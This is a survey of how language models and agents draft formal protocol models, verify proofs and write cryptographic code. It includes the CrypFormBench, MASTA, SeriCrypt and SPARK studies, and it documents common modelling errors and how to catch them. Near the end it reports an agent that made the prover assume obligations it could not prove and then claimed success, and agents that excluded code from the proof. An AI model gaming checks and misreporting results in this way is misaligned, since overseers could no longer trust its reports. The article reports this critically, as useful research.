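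Fault tests, which imitate real crashes fairly well by killing replicas at awkward moments, are also much less useful for security protocols. Random messages are a poor substitute for an attacker, since Lowe's attack depends on forwarding one particular ciphertext to one particular person. Secrecy is even harder to test, because a crash causes missing replies, while a protocol that leaks its keys can answer every request correctly and on time. For the stronger kinds of secrecy, the checker has to show that the attacker can't tell two runs apart, so no single run can reveal the failure.

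A-GREEMENT's agent could also improve its design a few milliseconds at a time because the benchmark measured speed. Security has no comparable score. Counting the attacks a checker finds doesn't help much, since a protocol with one attack may be as useless as one with five. A search guided only by speed will favour unsafe designs. Burgelin and colleagues note that the easiest way to make a consensus protocol faster is to wait for fewer replicas or skip a round, which breaks it. The equivalent in a security protocol is to leave out a nonce, a name or a signature.

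For a security protocol, the proof attempt should therefore come before the speed test, or at least happen in every round. At the per-token price of A-GREEMENT's agent, proving all ten implemented candidates would have cost roughly $1,800, which is affordable. A quick symbolic check would cost much less.

In the experiments with Rocq, 20 runs succeeded with detailed feedback and only one without it. An attack trace would give an agent the same sort of detail, which would probably help with security protocols too, although none of these five projects tested this. But a trace can only show how a protocol violates a goal that somebody has written down, so an agent that is also trying to save time could still remove protections that the goals don't mention, as APG did.

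## Can language models write the formal model that the checker needs?

By 2026, the best language models could turn a written description of a textbook protocol into a formal model that Tamarin accepts, with little human help. But some of the formal models omitted steps of the protocol or left the attacker no chance to interfere, and Tamarin still returned the expected verdict. A checker can't detect that a model differs from the description, because it analyzes only the model.

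Faithfulness is the degree to which a formal model and its specification match what the designers meant. An unfaithful model can produce a false attack or a false assurance. Designers usually catch false attacks, because when they read the trace they find a step that couldn't happen. False assurances are easier to miss, because a proof gives no one a similar reason to look for a mistake.

### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

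The formal model may make the attacker too weak. For example, a model of the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol might include only two users, Alice and Bob, both honest. Lowe's attack requires a dishonest user, so the checker would prove the flawed protocol secure.

A goal may be missing. If the model states only Alice's assurance about Bob, the same flawed protocol passes.

A goal may also be vacuous, meaning that it holds only because the event it mentions never occurs.

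Lastly, a party may know something it couldn't know. Curaba, D’Ambrosi and colleagues (2024), in *CryptoFormalEval*, give an example from a protocol that begins like this:

1. A → B: A, {A, M}K
2. B → A: N

Alice has just generated K and Bob doesn't have it, so he can't read the encrypted part. Claude 3 Opus wrote a rule in which Bob replies only if that part has the form {A, M}K. An attacker who sends random text in its place would get an answer from the real Bob but not from the modelled one, so the checker misses any attack that starts this way. Curaba and colleagues point out that although this kind of error can hide attacks, any attack the checker does find is genuine.

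If a generator writes its designs directly in Tamarin's language, they don't have to be translated from prose. All four errors remain possible, though, because somebody still has to specify what the attacker can do and what the protocol is meant to achieve.

### A goal that holds because nothing happens

The tutorial from Tamarin Prover has a protocol with two messages. A client sends a server a new key k, encrypted with the server's public key, and the server confirms by returning the hash h(k). Slightly simplified, the last two steps are:

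```
rule Server_answers:
  [ !Secret(S, skS), In( request ) ]
  -->
  [ Out( h(adec(request, skS)) ) ]

rule Client_finishes:
  [ Waiting(S, k), In( h(k) ) ]
  --[ SessKey(S, k) ]->
  [ ]
```

The secrecy goal is that if a client has finished with key k and the attacker knows k, then he must have stolen the server's secret key:

```
All S k #i #j. SessKey(S, k) @ i & K(k) @ j
  ==> (Ex #r. Reveal(S) @ r)
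```

Suppose a language model writes h(request) in the server's rule, so that the server hashes the ciphertext instead of the key k inside it. The client still waits for h(k), but the server never sends it. The attacker can't send it either unless he knows k, and to learn k he needs the server's secret key. No client finishes while that key is safe, so Tamarin proves the secrecy goal. It also proves the tutorial's authentication goals, because they make the same exception for a stolen key. The protocol passes every security test even though an honest client and server can't complete it.

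A reachability test exposes the mistake:

```
lemma can_finish: exists-trace
  "Ex S k #i. SessKey(S, k) @ i
     & not (Ex #r. Reveal(S) @ r)"
```

This lemma requires Tamarin to find at least one run in which a client finishes and the server's key is safe. Only the correct model has such a run. Without the lemma's last line, the broken model would also pass, because an attacker who has stolen the server's key can decrypt k and send h(k) himself.

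A protocol with several branches needs more than one such lemma, since the main exchange may work while a key update never happens. Each event in a goal needs its own test. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) uses Tamarin to compare the ways software agents pay for things, and it requires reachability results on both sides of each comparison before drawing a conclusion.

*LASA* (2025), a paper on checking hardware designs, gives a more general definition, under which a formula holds vacuously if some part of it doesn't affect whether it holds. One can test a part by replacing it with "true" and then with "false" and comparing the verdicts. Replacing K(k) with "true" turns the secrecy goal into a claim that no client ever finishes unless the server's key has leaked. Replacing it with "false" makes the goal hold automatically. In the correct model only the second version holds,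 but in the broken model both do, so there the attacker's knowledge of k doesn't affect the result.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar check for the proof assistant Lean. The check replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still compiles, the assumptions most likely contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. A formal statement that had passed an earlier test prompted this check. The earlier test translated the statement back into ordinary language and compared it with the original, and the translation was judged faithful.

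### From bad syntax to wrong meanings

In most early tests, language models couldn't write the checkers' languages. Curaba and colleagues created 15 new protocols, each with a flaw, and asked models to find the flaw by writing the protocol in Tamarin. They tried five language models on five of the protocols, and none earned the full four points on any protocol. OpenAI's o1-preview could describe a valid attack in four of the five cases without Tamarin, but it scored only two or three points because its Tamarin code was wrong.

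In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a goal vacuous by misplacing a label. The goal was that one party should never send the same M twice, and the label that records the sending belonged on the third message. Claude put it on the first, in a rule that also created M as a fresh random value. Each fresh value is created only once, so the label could never occur twice with the same M, whatever happened to M afterwards. The goal therefore held even though the protocol was open to replay.

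In *LLM-aided automatic modeling for security protocol verification*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the language model only to parse the protocol description. A user settled any ambiguities, and ordinary algorithms then built the formal model in stages. The researchers proved that these later stages preserve the meaning. Their system produced correct models for 10 of 18 real protocols.

A much larger test came in 2026. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CrypFormBench*, collected 700 formal models for seven checking tools, including Tamarin, ProVerif, CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt. They set language models five tasks:

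- explain a formal model
- write one from a description
- fill in missing parts
- translate a model from one tool's language to another's
- repair a faulty model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 48.7 points out of 100. When it had to write a formal model from a description, the checker could analyze only 15% of its attempts, and the verdict was right for 62% of those, or about 9% of all attempts. Filling in missing parts of a model was much easier. The checker could analyze 62% of those attempts, and the verdict was right for 93% of the ones it analyzed. All nine language models tested were old by the time the results appeared, so these numbers understate what current ones can do. Even with these older models, adding three examples to the prompt raised the average share of first drafts that the checker could analyze from 6.6% to 24.9%.

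The language models' errors are more informative than their scores. When DeepSeek-R1 translated an insecure protocol from the ISO/IEC 9798 family for Scyther, another symbolic checker, it left out the security claims and the steps in which the parties receive messages, so the protocol came out as safe. Grok-3's formal model of NAXOS, a secure key-exchange protocol, sent the session key over the network, which made the protocol look broken.

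The benchmark's main scoring was lenient about missing goals because it labelled a protocol safe if no goal in the model failed. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore scored each goal separately for Scyther and Tamarin, which report results goal by goal. Accuracy fell by about 10% on average for completion and repair, and by more for formal models written from scratch. They also found that language models were better at fixing code that didn't compile than code that compiled but gave the wrong verdict. A compiler error usually points to a particular line, while the mistake behind a wrong verdict could be in any part of the code.

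Syntax is no longer much of an obstacle. Duclos (2026), in *From natural language to cryptographic protocol specifications*, tested 15 language models on writing 104 protocols for CPSA, a symbolic checker. Up to 97% of frontier models' output was syntactically valid, and a small fine-tuned model that runs on modest hardware reached 71%. Reference examples improved the output, while detailed instructions made it worse. But valid syntax is weak evidence that a formal model is faithful to the protocol, since the model of the server that hashes the wrong thing is also valid Tamarin code.

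### Right verdicts from wrong models

A stronger language model can make errors that are harder to see. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a language model drafts a structured summary of the protocol, a person corrects it, and the system then generates the formal model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, people made 12 corrections across 18 protocols. Tamarin accepted all 18 models, and 14 gave the expected results. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, people made 1,302 corrections. Tamarin again accepted all 18 models, but only nine gave the expected results.

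The researchers then compared GPT-5.5's models with ones written by experts. A score of 1 means that the two contain exactly the same elements.

| Part of the model | Average agreement |
|---|---:|
| Where values come from | 0.71 |
| Cryptographic operations | 0.66 |
| Structure of messages | 0.56 |
| Checks on received values | 0.48 |

Some disagreement is harmless, because there is more than one good way to model a protocol, but in two cases it wasn't. In GPT-5.5's model of EDHOC, a key exchange for small devices, a single process plays both parties. It sends the first message, writes the reply and then verifies its own signature. The process never receives the reply from the network, so the attacker can't tamper with it. The SSH model later treats values that the server created as if the other party had sent them. It also leaves out the user's signed response and the server's final check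 of it.

Both models are among the 14 successes, and the reviewers had corrected nothing in the summary for either. Producing the expected verdict is therefore weak evidence that a model is faithful. For example, if the right answer is "secure", a model in which the attacker can do nothing will also produce that answer.

One automatic test did show signs of the problem. It checks whether the summary explains how each party got the values it uses. For EDHOC, the test found an explanation in only 24% of cases. But GPT-5.5's average over all 18 protocols was only 45%, so low scores were too common to identify the bad models.

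### A summary that people can audit

The structured summary, which Li, Cai and colleagues call Protocol IR, is still a useful idea. It lists who creates each value and who starts out knowing it, what each message contains, what each party checks, and what the attacker can do. A protocol designer can review these entries without learning Tamarin's language. The system also suggests where to look first, by giving each entry a priority:

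priority = max(1 − evidence, 1 − consistency) × impact

All three inputs run from 0 to 1. Evidence measures how directly the description supports the entry, consistency measures how well the entry fits the others, and impact measures how much damage a mistake would do. A check that has no basis in the text and could invalidate the whole result gets priority 1. An entry with full support and no conflicts gets 0, whatever its impact.

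KEMTLS, a variant of TLS designed to resist quantum computers, shows how this can help. Its description says the server's certificate travels in the same "flight" as, or together with, the server's first message. The language model misread this and put the server's long-term public key inside that first message, which is unencrypted. The certificate is a separate item, encrypted with a key that both parties derive from the first message. The system assigned high confidence to the contents of the faulty message because every item in it appears in the description. It instead flagged the client's checks, because no sentence supported the roles and messages it had assigned to them. A reviewer then split the message in two, and Tamarin returned the expected result for all five goals.

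Reviewing the summary doesn't guarantee that the final model is faithful. For EDHOC, the system may have introduced the error after the review, when it turned the approved entries into code. Li, Cai and colleagues haven't proved that this step preserves the entries' meaning, and reviewing the code would require the expertise that the summary was supposed to replace.

Their system has a sensible rule for repairs. It may fix syntax on its own, but it must send any change to the goals, the labels or the attacker's powers back to a person. Without this rule, feedback from the checker could make the model worse, because the easiest way to get a failing goal to pass is to take a power away from the attacker. An automatic generator should lock the goals and the attacker's powers, as ShannonProver locks its theorem.

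### Separate agents for the protocol and its goals

*MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) removes people from the process altogether and divides the work among three agents. The Architect turns the description into Tamarin rules and runs a reachability test after adding each one, so when a test fails, the cause is usually the rule it just added. The Auditor reads the same description and writes the goals. The Arbiter reads Tamarin's results and decides which agent should act next.

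In one run, after the Architect had finished a working model of an ISO/IEC 9798 protocol, the Auditor replaced four labels in the rules with its own while adding goals. The reachability test depended on the old labels. A secrecy goal failed, and the Auditor noted that it had broken its instructions. The Arbiter stopped the Auditor and returned the model to the Architect, which restored the old labels beside the new ones. All five goals then passed. Without the reachability test, the secrecy failure might have looked like an attack on the protocol.

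The benchmark has 149 tasks based on 10 protocols with public Tamarin models. The description includes a harmless change to the protocol in 101 tasks and a planted flaw in 38. Xiao and colleagues compared MASTA with three general coding agents. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| | MASTA | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model | Qwen 3.5-plus | Qwen 3.5-plus | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
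| Protocol steps match the expert's | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.724 | 0.615 |
| Goals match | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.643 | 0.586 |
| Verdicts match | 0.567 | 0.526 | 0.594 | 0.534 |
| Harmless changes reflected | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
| Planted flaws exposed | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.753 | 0.961 |

MASTA and OpenCode use the same language model, so the gap between their results is the best evidence for the three-agent design. The gap is largest for the goals. MASTA took 21 minutes per task on average and used about a quarter as many tokens as OpenCode.

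The perfect score in the last row looks better than it is. A planted flaw counts as exposed if Tamarin finds a violation of at least one goal that the flaw should break, even if Tamarin would find the same violation in the original protocol. The "verdicts match" row tests for that, and MASTA scored 0.567 there.

That row also includes a penalty for vacuous proofs. If the expert's proof of a goal has 20 steps and the generated model's proof has five, the goal scores 5/20 of a point. The idea is that a proof about a protocol that never runs tends to be short. The test is crude because a correct, cleanly written model can also have a short proof. Tamarin's proof of secrecy for the correct tutorial protocol, for example, has only five steps. The test also needs an expert's model for comparison, which nobody has for a new protocol.

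In a smaller experiment with five protocols, Xiao and colleagues removed the Arbiter, and the scores for goals, verdicts and planted flaws all dropped to zero. They conclude that the Arbiter is essential. But OpenCode exposed 87% of the planted flaws in the full benchmark without an Arbiter, so it is more likely that dividing the work between two agents fails if nothing coordinates them.

Separate agents can also make the same mistake. The Architect and the Auditor read the same text and run on the same language model, so both may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and their work would be consistent despite the error. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's training data may have included the experts' versions of some of these protocols. That exposure can't help with a protocol that an AI system has just invented.

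### Variants that must fail

Planted flaws are useful outside benchmarks too. For example, a user can delete Bob's name from the second message in a model of Lowe's repaired protocol and run Tamarin again. Tamarin should now find Lowe's attack. If it proves the damaged version secure, the model may have no dishonest users, or the goal that Lowe's attack violates may be missing or vacuous. This test takes seconds and can reveal three of the four errors.

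A newly generated protocol has no known attack to look for, but a program can remove each field, check and layer of encryption in turn. Some of these removals should break a security goal. If one breaks nothing, the part may be redundant, the model may be wrong, or the part may serve a purpose that nobody wrote down as a goal. For example, APG removed the encryption around Nb in 2000, although it served such an unstated purpose. A person has to decide which explanation applies, but the test gives them a short list of parts to review.

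Li, Cai and colleagues did something similar with GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. Their question was whether an attacker could get a file that he had built into a later step with special privileges. They modelled three rules for choosing the file:

- Choose by name alone. The attacker can substitute a file from another run.
- Accept only a file from the run that triggered the privileged step. This stops the substitution, but the run may itself come from a fork, a copy of the project that the attacker controls.
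- Also check which repository and branch the run came from. This blocks the fork.

Tamarin confirmed this and produced attack traces for the weaker rules. It also found a run in which the strictest rule accepts a legitimate file, so that rule isn't secure only because it rejects everything. The three results together are more convincing than a proof of the strictest rule alone, because they show that the model's attacker is strong enough to succeed when the defence is missing.

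Even so, tests of a model can't show that its rules match the real system. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a study of machine-checked proofs about games, planted errors to test its checks. An audit flagged all six vacuous theorems. But neither of the paper's two checking methods detected any of the errors planted in the game's rules, because every proof was correct for the altered rules. To find such errors, somebody has to compare the rules with the game itself.

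### A key that neither party could compute

In quantum key distribution, two parties obtain a shared key by measuring quantum particles, and an eavesdropper can be detected because she disturbs the particles. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean*, Ben-Shahar, Morag and colleagues (2026) used agents based on Claude and GPT to write a complete security proof for one such protocol, BB84.

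After the measurements, Alice has a string of bits x and Bob has a string y. These should match, but noise or an eavesdropper may have changed some of the bits. Alice therefore publishes some information about x that lets Bob correct his errors, and each of them then computes the final key from their own string. An early version by the agents instead defined the key as a hash of x and y together. Neither Alice nor Bob has both strings, so neither could compute it. The definition is still mathematically valid, and it guarantees matching keys however much x and y differ, because both parties would hash the same pair of strings.

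This was valid in Lean, so Lean accepted it, and people found the error in review. Because Lean checked the proofs, the reviewers could spend their time on the definitions and the theorem statement. Ben-Shahar and colleagues then built a small language inside Lean for writing protocols. Each action belongs to one party and can use only that party's data and public announcements, all of which the eavesdropper also hears. Writing the faulty key in this language would require one party to announce their string first, and the security proof would then fail.

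This result could also have been vacuous, because a protocol that always aborts counts as perfectly secure. The definition of security compares the real protocol with an ideal one, in which a fresh random key replaces Alice's and Bob's keys at the end of each successful run. Aborted runs are left unchanged, so a protocol that always aborts is identical to its ideal version. To rule this out, Ben-Shahar and colleagues proved a second theorem, which limits the probability of aborting when there is no eavesdropper and the noise stays within a set range. This is stronger than a reachability test in Tamarin, which a protocol would pass even if only one run in a billion succeeded.

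## Does a proved design stay secure once it is written as code?

A design that has been proved secure can still become an insecure program, because the proof covers a model that has no bytes, memory or clock. In two studies published in 2026, language models often made mistakes when they wrote cryptographic code in a single attempt. Researchers can now link a program to a proof in several ways, sometimes using agents for most of the work, but each method covers only some of the steps between the specification and the running program.

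### What a design proof leaves out

In Lowe's repaired protocol, Alice receives {Na, Nb, B}pk(A). In a Tamarin model this is a term with three parts, and she compares two of them with what she expects. Her software receives a string of bytes, so the programmer has to handle several things that the model takes for granted:

- The software must work out where each field ends. If names vary in length and nothing marks the boundaries, the same bytes can have two readings. (AGVI's code generator labelled each field with its type to prevent this sort of confusion.)
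- It must keep track of where it is in the protocol, and refuse message 2 if it never sent message 1.
- Every nonce in the model is new and unpredictable. In a program this is true only if the code calls a secure random number generator each time.
- If the program compares a secret with an attacker's guess byte by byte and stops at the first difference, the time it takes shows how many bytes were right.
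- A program that trusts a length field from a stranger may read past the end of the message and send back whatever else is in its memory. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 could leak servers' secret keys this way.

Proofs in the computational model do treat messages as strings of bits, but they usually leave out timing and memory errors too.

### How often generated code is flawed

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, February 2026) tested seven models on 150 small programming tasks, such as encrypting a message and storing it. Each task came in three versions. The insecure version pushed the model towards a mistake, for instance with an instruction to disable certificate checks for compatibility. The neutral version was a request for production-ready code, and the secure version listed good practices and forbade known errors. Each model answered every prompt five times in Python. Another model,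 GPT-4o, then searched the code for 58 types of weakness and had to cite the lines at fault.

The table shows the percentage of programs with at least one weakness.

| Model | Secure prompt | Neutral prompt | Insecure prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 51.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 72.8 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 73.3 | 76.1 | 81.7 |
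| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.7 | 73.6 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 85.7 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| All models | 71.7 | 74.2 | 76.9 |

Asking for secure code lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the neutral prompt. GPT-5.1 Codex did worse with the secure prompt than with the insecure one. Manolov and colleagues say that models often avoided the mistake named in the prompt but made others it didn't mention.

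These rates probably overstate the danger. GPT-4o was given only the code, not the task, and its verdicts were right about 86% of the time on 210 programs that people checked. Its list of weaknesses includes keeping a password in memory for longer than necessary and hard-coding the signature algorithm, neither of which lets an attacker in by itself. Oddly, the best score went to Qwen2.5 Coder, a small model from 2024. Perhaps the stronger models wrote longer programs, which gave GPT-4o more code to find weaknesses in.

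*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder wrote to encrypt and decrypt with AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Using four prompts and ten samples for each combination of model, algorithm and prompt, the study collected 240 programs, of which only 56 compiled. The study's own rule-based checker flagged 32 of the 56 (57%). All 32 crash when a cryptographic operation fails, so an attacker may be able to stop them with a malformed message.

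Only two of the 56 programs had critical flaws. One contained the key "an example very very secret key." The other generated a nonce correctly and then used it for two encryptions, which can help an attacker forge messages. CodeQL, a widely used general-purpose scanner, missed both. It raised two false alarms about another program because it flagged an array of zeros without accounting for the next line, which filled the array with random bytes.

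One prompt in this study warned against hard-coded keys, repeated nonces and crashes, and named the functions to use instead. With this prompt, 28% of the programs compiled, compared with 35% for a plain request. Neither of the two critical flaws appeared in programs written with this prompt, but two flaws are too few to show that the warnings helped. Another prompt made the model answer questions about nonces and keys before writing code, and only 7% of those programs compiled. Most of the programs that failed to compile called functions that don't exist.

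The researchers also set the models to give the most predictable answer, so the ten samples for each combination may be near-copies, and the 240 programs may include little more than 24 distinct ones. Compilation failures matter less today, because an agent can run the compiler and fix the errors it reports. But code that repeats a nonce compiles without errors, so an agent needs some other check to find the repetition.

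### Letting ordinary code do the computing

Some tasks must be done exactly right. For example, near the end of a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client sends a Finished message with a value computed from a secret key and a hash of all the earlier messages. The key comes from a chain of other keys, and one wrong byte anywhere in the chain makes the server reject the message.

*SeriCrypt* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between a language model and an ordinary program. The language model describes each message and records where every field gets its value. The value may be a constant, a random number, an entry from a local file, a copy of part of an earlier message, a length, or the result of a formula. The program then evaluates the formulas, does any encryption needed and produces the bytes.

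SeriCrypt completed handshakes with existing servers in all 10 configurations tested, covering versions of TLS, SSH, the IKE key exchange for IPsec, and TLCP, a Chinese standard. For comparison, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to write a complete client for each of six protocols, five times each. All 30 clients failed to complete a handshake, most often because they derived the keys incorrectly.

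The comparison overstates SeriCrypt's advantage, though. Its descriptions were more than 94% accurate on average, and people corrected the remaining errors against the protocol standards before the handshakes succeeded. Chen and colleagues report no such corrections to the 30 clients. For SeriCrypt, people also wrote a configuration file and about 120 lines of code per protocol to read the server's replies. The result supports the narrower claim that a model's errors are easier to find and fix in a short description than in a whole program.

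The tool is meant for testing other people's software. By altering single fields while keeping the cryptography valid, it found five places where servers broke their standards, four of them previously unknown. For example, TLSE, a small TLS library, accepted a certificate signed with MD5, a hash function that has been broken for years.

### Extracting the model from the program

Usually, one person writes the formal model and another writes the program. *AutoTam* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2026) starts with the program and generates the Tamarin model from it. This largely settles whether the model matches the code, but not whether the code does what its designers wanted.

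The programmer uses a small language made for protocols, in which a program consists of states and the steps between them. Suppose a step splits a ten-byte message in half, adds five random bytes to the second half and sends the result:

```
first, second = split(msg, 5)
new = GenSecret(5)
reply = concat(second, new)
send(fd, reply)
```

AutoTam turns this into one Tamarin rule, shown here slightly simplified:

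```
rule Step:
  [ State1(fd), In(<first, second>), Fr(~new) ]
  --[ Step(first, second, ~new) ]->
  [ State2(fd, second, ~new), Out(<second, ~new>) ]
```

Wilson and colleagues prove that every run of the programs has a matching trace in the generated model. If Tamarin shows that the attacker never learns a key in any trace, the attacker never learns it in any run. The reverse isn't true, because the model allows some runs that the programs don't. A reachability test on the model therefore can't guarantee that the programs will finish, so the researchers had to run them to check.

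The theorem depends on some restrictions in the language. When a step fails, for example because a message has the wrong format, the program goes back and tries the next possible step. If the failed step had already overwritten a variable that the next one uses, the program could do something that no trace in the model covers, so AutoTam doesn't allow such steps.

The first test case was a Diffie–Hellman exchange in which each party signs both public values and both identifiers. The two programs have 68 and 74 lines, and Tamarin proved secrecy and injective agreement in about three seconds without help. The second was WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol. Tamarin needed six minutes and an extra lemma, which the researchers found by studying where the search got stuck. They proved secrecy and agreement for WireGuard's handshake, but nothing about the data sent afterwards. Their program works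 with the official versions and runs about as fast as one of them, although it omits some features, such as protection against flooding.

Wilson and colleagues checked the programs for memory errors with KLEE, a tool that explores every path a program can take for arbitrary input. KLEE followed 4,120 paths through WireGuard's responder in about 17 minutes and found no errors. This check was limited to packets of up to 512 bytes and a single data message. Neither analysis covers timing.

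People wrote both programs, and the security goals came from templates. The proof assumes perfect cryptography, as is usual in the symbolic model, and that each built-in function behaves like its counterpart in Tamarin. For instance, concat joins two byte strings with no separator, while the model uses a pair that can be split in only one way. The two match only if the receiver always splits the bytes in the same place.

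The method is well suited to catching missing checks. If a programmer forgot to verify Bob's signature, the generated model would lack that check too, and Tamarin would find the attack. None of this work used a language model, but an agent could write the programs, and Tamarin would then analyse the agent's actual code.

### Writing the code and its proof together

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes a large collection of security software that agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language. The tool GNATprove breaks the claim that a program is correct into small statements called proof obligations, such as "this index never falls outside the array", and passes them to automatic solvers. The agents used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of the code or proofs.

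GNATprove discharged all 49,280 obligations. Of these, 5,039 belong to a data structure that a person wrote, and the rest cover the agents' code:

| Software | Obligations | What the proofs establish |
|---|---:|---|
| Cryptographic library | 34,820 | Correct results for the hash functions, AES and X25519 key exchange; no run-time errors in the rest |
| TLS 1.3 and a chat client | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
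| Certificate authority | 2,696 | Correct parsing; no run-time errors in the rest |
| IKEv2 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| SSH | 1,190 | No run-time errors |

Run-time errors here are faults such as overflows and reads outside an array. Ruling them out would prevent a bug like Heartbleed, but a program without them can still compute the wrong result. The collection contains no proof that any of its protocols is secure, or even that the code follows the protocol.

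The SSH program shows what can go wrong. After the key exchange, both sides derive several keys by hashing a shared secret K, a hash H of the exchange, a letter X that says which key is wanted, and a session identifier. The standard requires

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session identifier)

but the agent wrote

HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session identifier)

GNATprove accepted the program because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The handshake with OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, also seemed to work because it depends only on H. Then the first encrypted packet decrypted to the wrong text because the two sides had different keys. If the agent had tested its client only against its own server, the test would have passed because both would have made the same mistake.

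This error probably did not weaken security, since the misordered hash should be just as hard to predict. Testing against other software is good at finding errors that stop honest parties from communicating, but much worse at finding a missing security check, because a client that never verifies the server's signature still works with every honest server.

Another bug was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs still succeeded, and the code matched the published test values for that version. Only the test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

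The agents also tried to get around the prover. During the first attempt at another post-quantum scheme, an agent couldn't prove some proof obligations, so it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and forbade it. Agents later excluded whole sections of code from the proof, which he couldn't ban outright because code that handles network connections has to be excluded.

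The guarantees depend on specifications that an agent wrote and a person reviewed. They also assume that the compiler is correct and that the operating system supplies good random numbers. The proofs don't cover timing, so Philipp tested some of the cryptographic code with tools that check whether its running time depends on secrets.

Philipp spent about six hours supervising the work on FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version with the same kind of proof. He calls this single comparison illustrative and estimates that supervision takes 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand.

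### Proving security from the source code up

*CatCrypt* (Spitters, 2026) presents a library for connecting programs to proofs of security in the computational model. It reports machine-checked security theorems for 172 protocols and constructions, most of which had never had a machine-checked proof. For 110 of them, a tool called Hax translates a reference implementation from the programming language Rust into Lean. A proof in Lean then establishes a limit on any attacker's advantage. Reference implementations are written for clarity, so a faster version would need its own argument that it behaves the same way.

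The theorems assume that certain problems, such as DDH, are hard. As in any reduction, the program that uses the attacker to solve the hard problem must be about as fast as the attacker. Otherwise the program could try every key, and the theorem would hold even for a broken protocol. *CatCrypt Core*, the documentation for the central part of the library, describes machine-checked time limits that rule this out.

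Spitters used generative AI to build the library in two months, at a rate of about three constructions a day. A single protocol used to take experts months. He compared every security bound with the published source and planned further audits of the specifications, which Lean can't check.

The translation from Rust is another weak point. The company Cryspen uses Hax to verify parts of its cryptographic library, libcrux. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, February 2026), written for Cryspen, states that all the bugs found so far were in unverified code, such as the wrappers around verified functions. Symbolic Software (2026), a company that audits cryptographic code, replied with three bugs from the verified part, two of them in a mathematical specification. The fullest count, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), comes from the same company and lists thirteen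 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan is therefore right about where most bugs occur, but the verified part had some too. He also acknowledges that an older verified library, HACL*, had two errors in its specifications over nine years.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, then examined Hax itself and found ways the translated model can differ from the program. For instance, when a sum is too large for its variable, a Rust program stops with an error in test builds but silently continues with a wrong number in release builds. The model includes only the test-build behaviour.

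In another example, from Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), the code should clear one bit of a secret key but sets it by mistake, and the next line tells the prover to assume that the bit is clear. This assumption contradicts what the code does, so the prover accepts every later claim in that function. Tests that sign a message and verify the signature still pass. A person or an agent would have to write the false assumption, as an agent did with GNATprove.

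Kobeissi studied the version of Hax that produces code for a different prover, F*, so these problems may not all affect CatCrypt. Spitters has also verified a substantial part of the translator in Lean. Other projects use Aeneas, which avoids some of the gaps by translating Rust at a later stage of compilation. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how the company's engineers combine Aeneas with Lean and AI agents. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar system for production code. These two projects aim to show that code matches its specification, not that the scheme can withstand an attacker.

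*libshrincs* (2026) presents two kinds of proof for a small C library intended for use with Bitcoin. One shows that the scheme is secure, and the other shows that the C code follows the same specification. Both use the proof checker Rocq, and language models produced most of the proofs under human guidance. The developer also wrote a tutorial for people who have never used Rocq on how to review the definitions, the assumptions and the final theorem.

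## What new risks come with cheap protocol designs?

A protocol can have a correct proof and matching code and still fail. The mathematical problem behind its encryption may be easier to solve than people thought, its designer may have hidden a weakness in a part of the system that the model doesn't cover, or it may share keys with another protocol that nobody considered. People have known about these dangers for decades, but AI agents can now produce a design and its proof in hours. There will be many more designs to check, and the number of people able to check them has hardly changed.

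### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

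A HAWK public key describes an ordinary square grid of points in disguise, and the secret key undoes the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a certain symmetry of the grid, called a nontrivial automorphism, would lead to an attack, but they hadn't settled whether anybody could find one in HAWK's case. One of the Mythos agents rejected the idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The person running the agents had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice.

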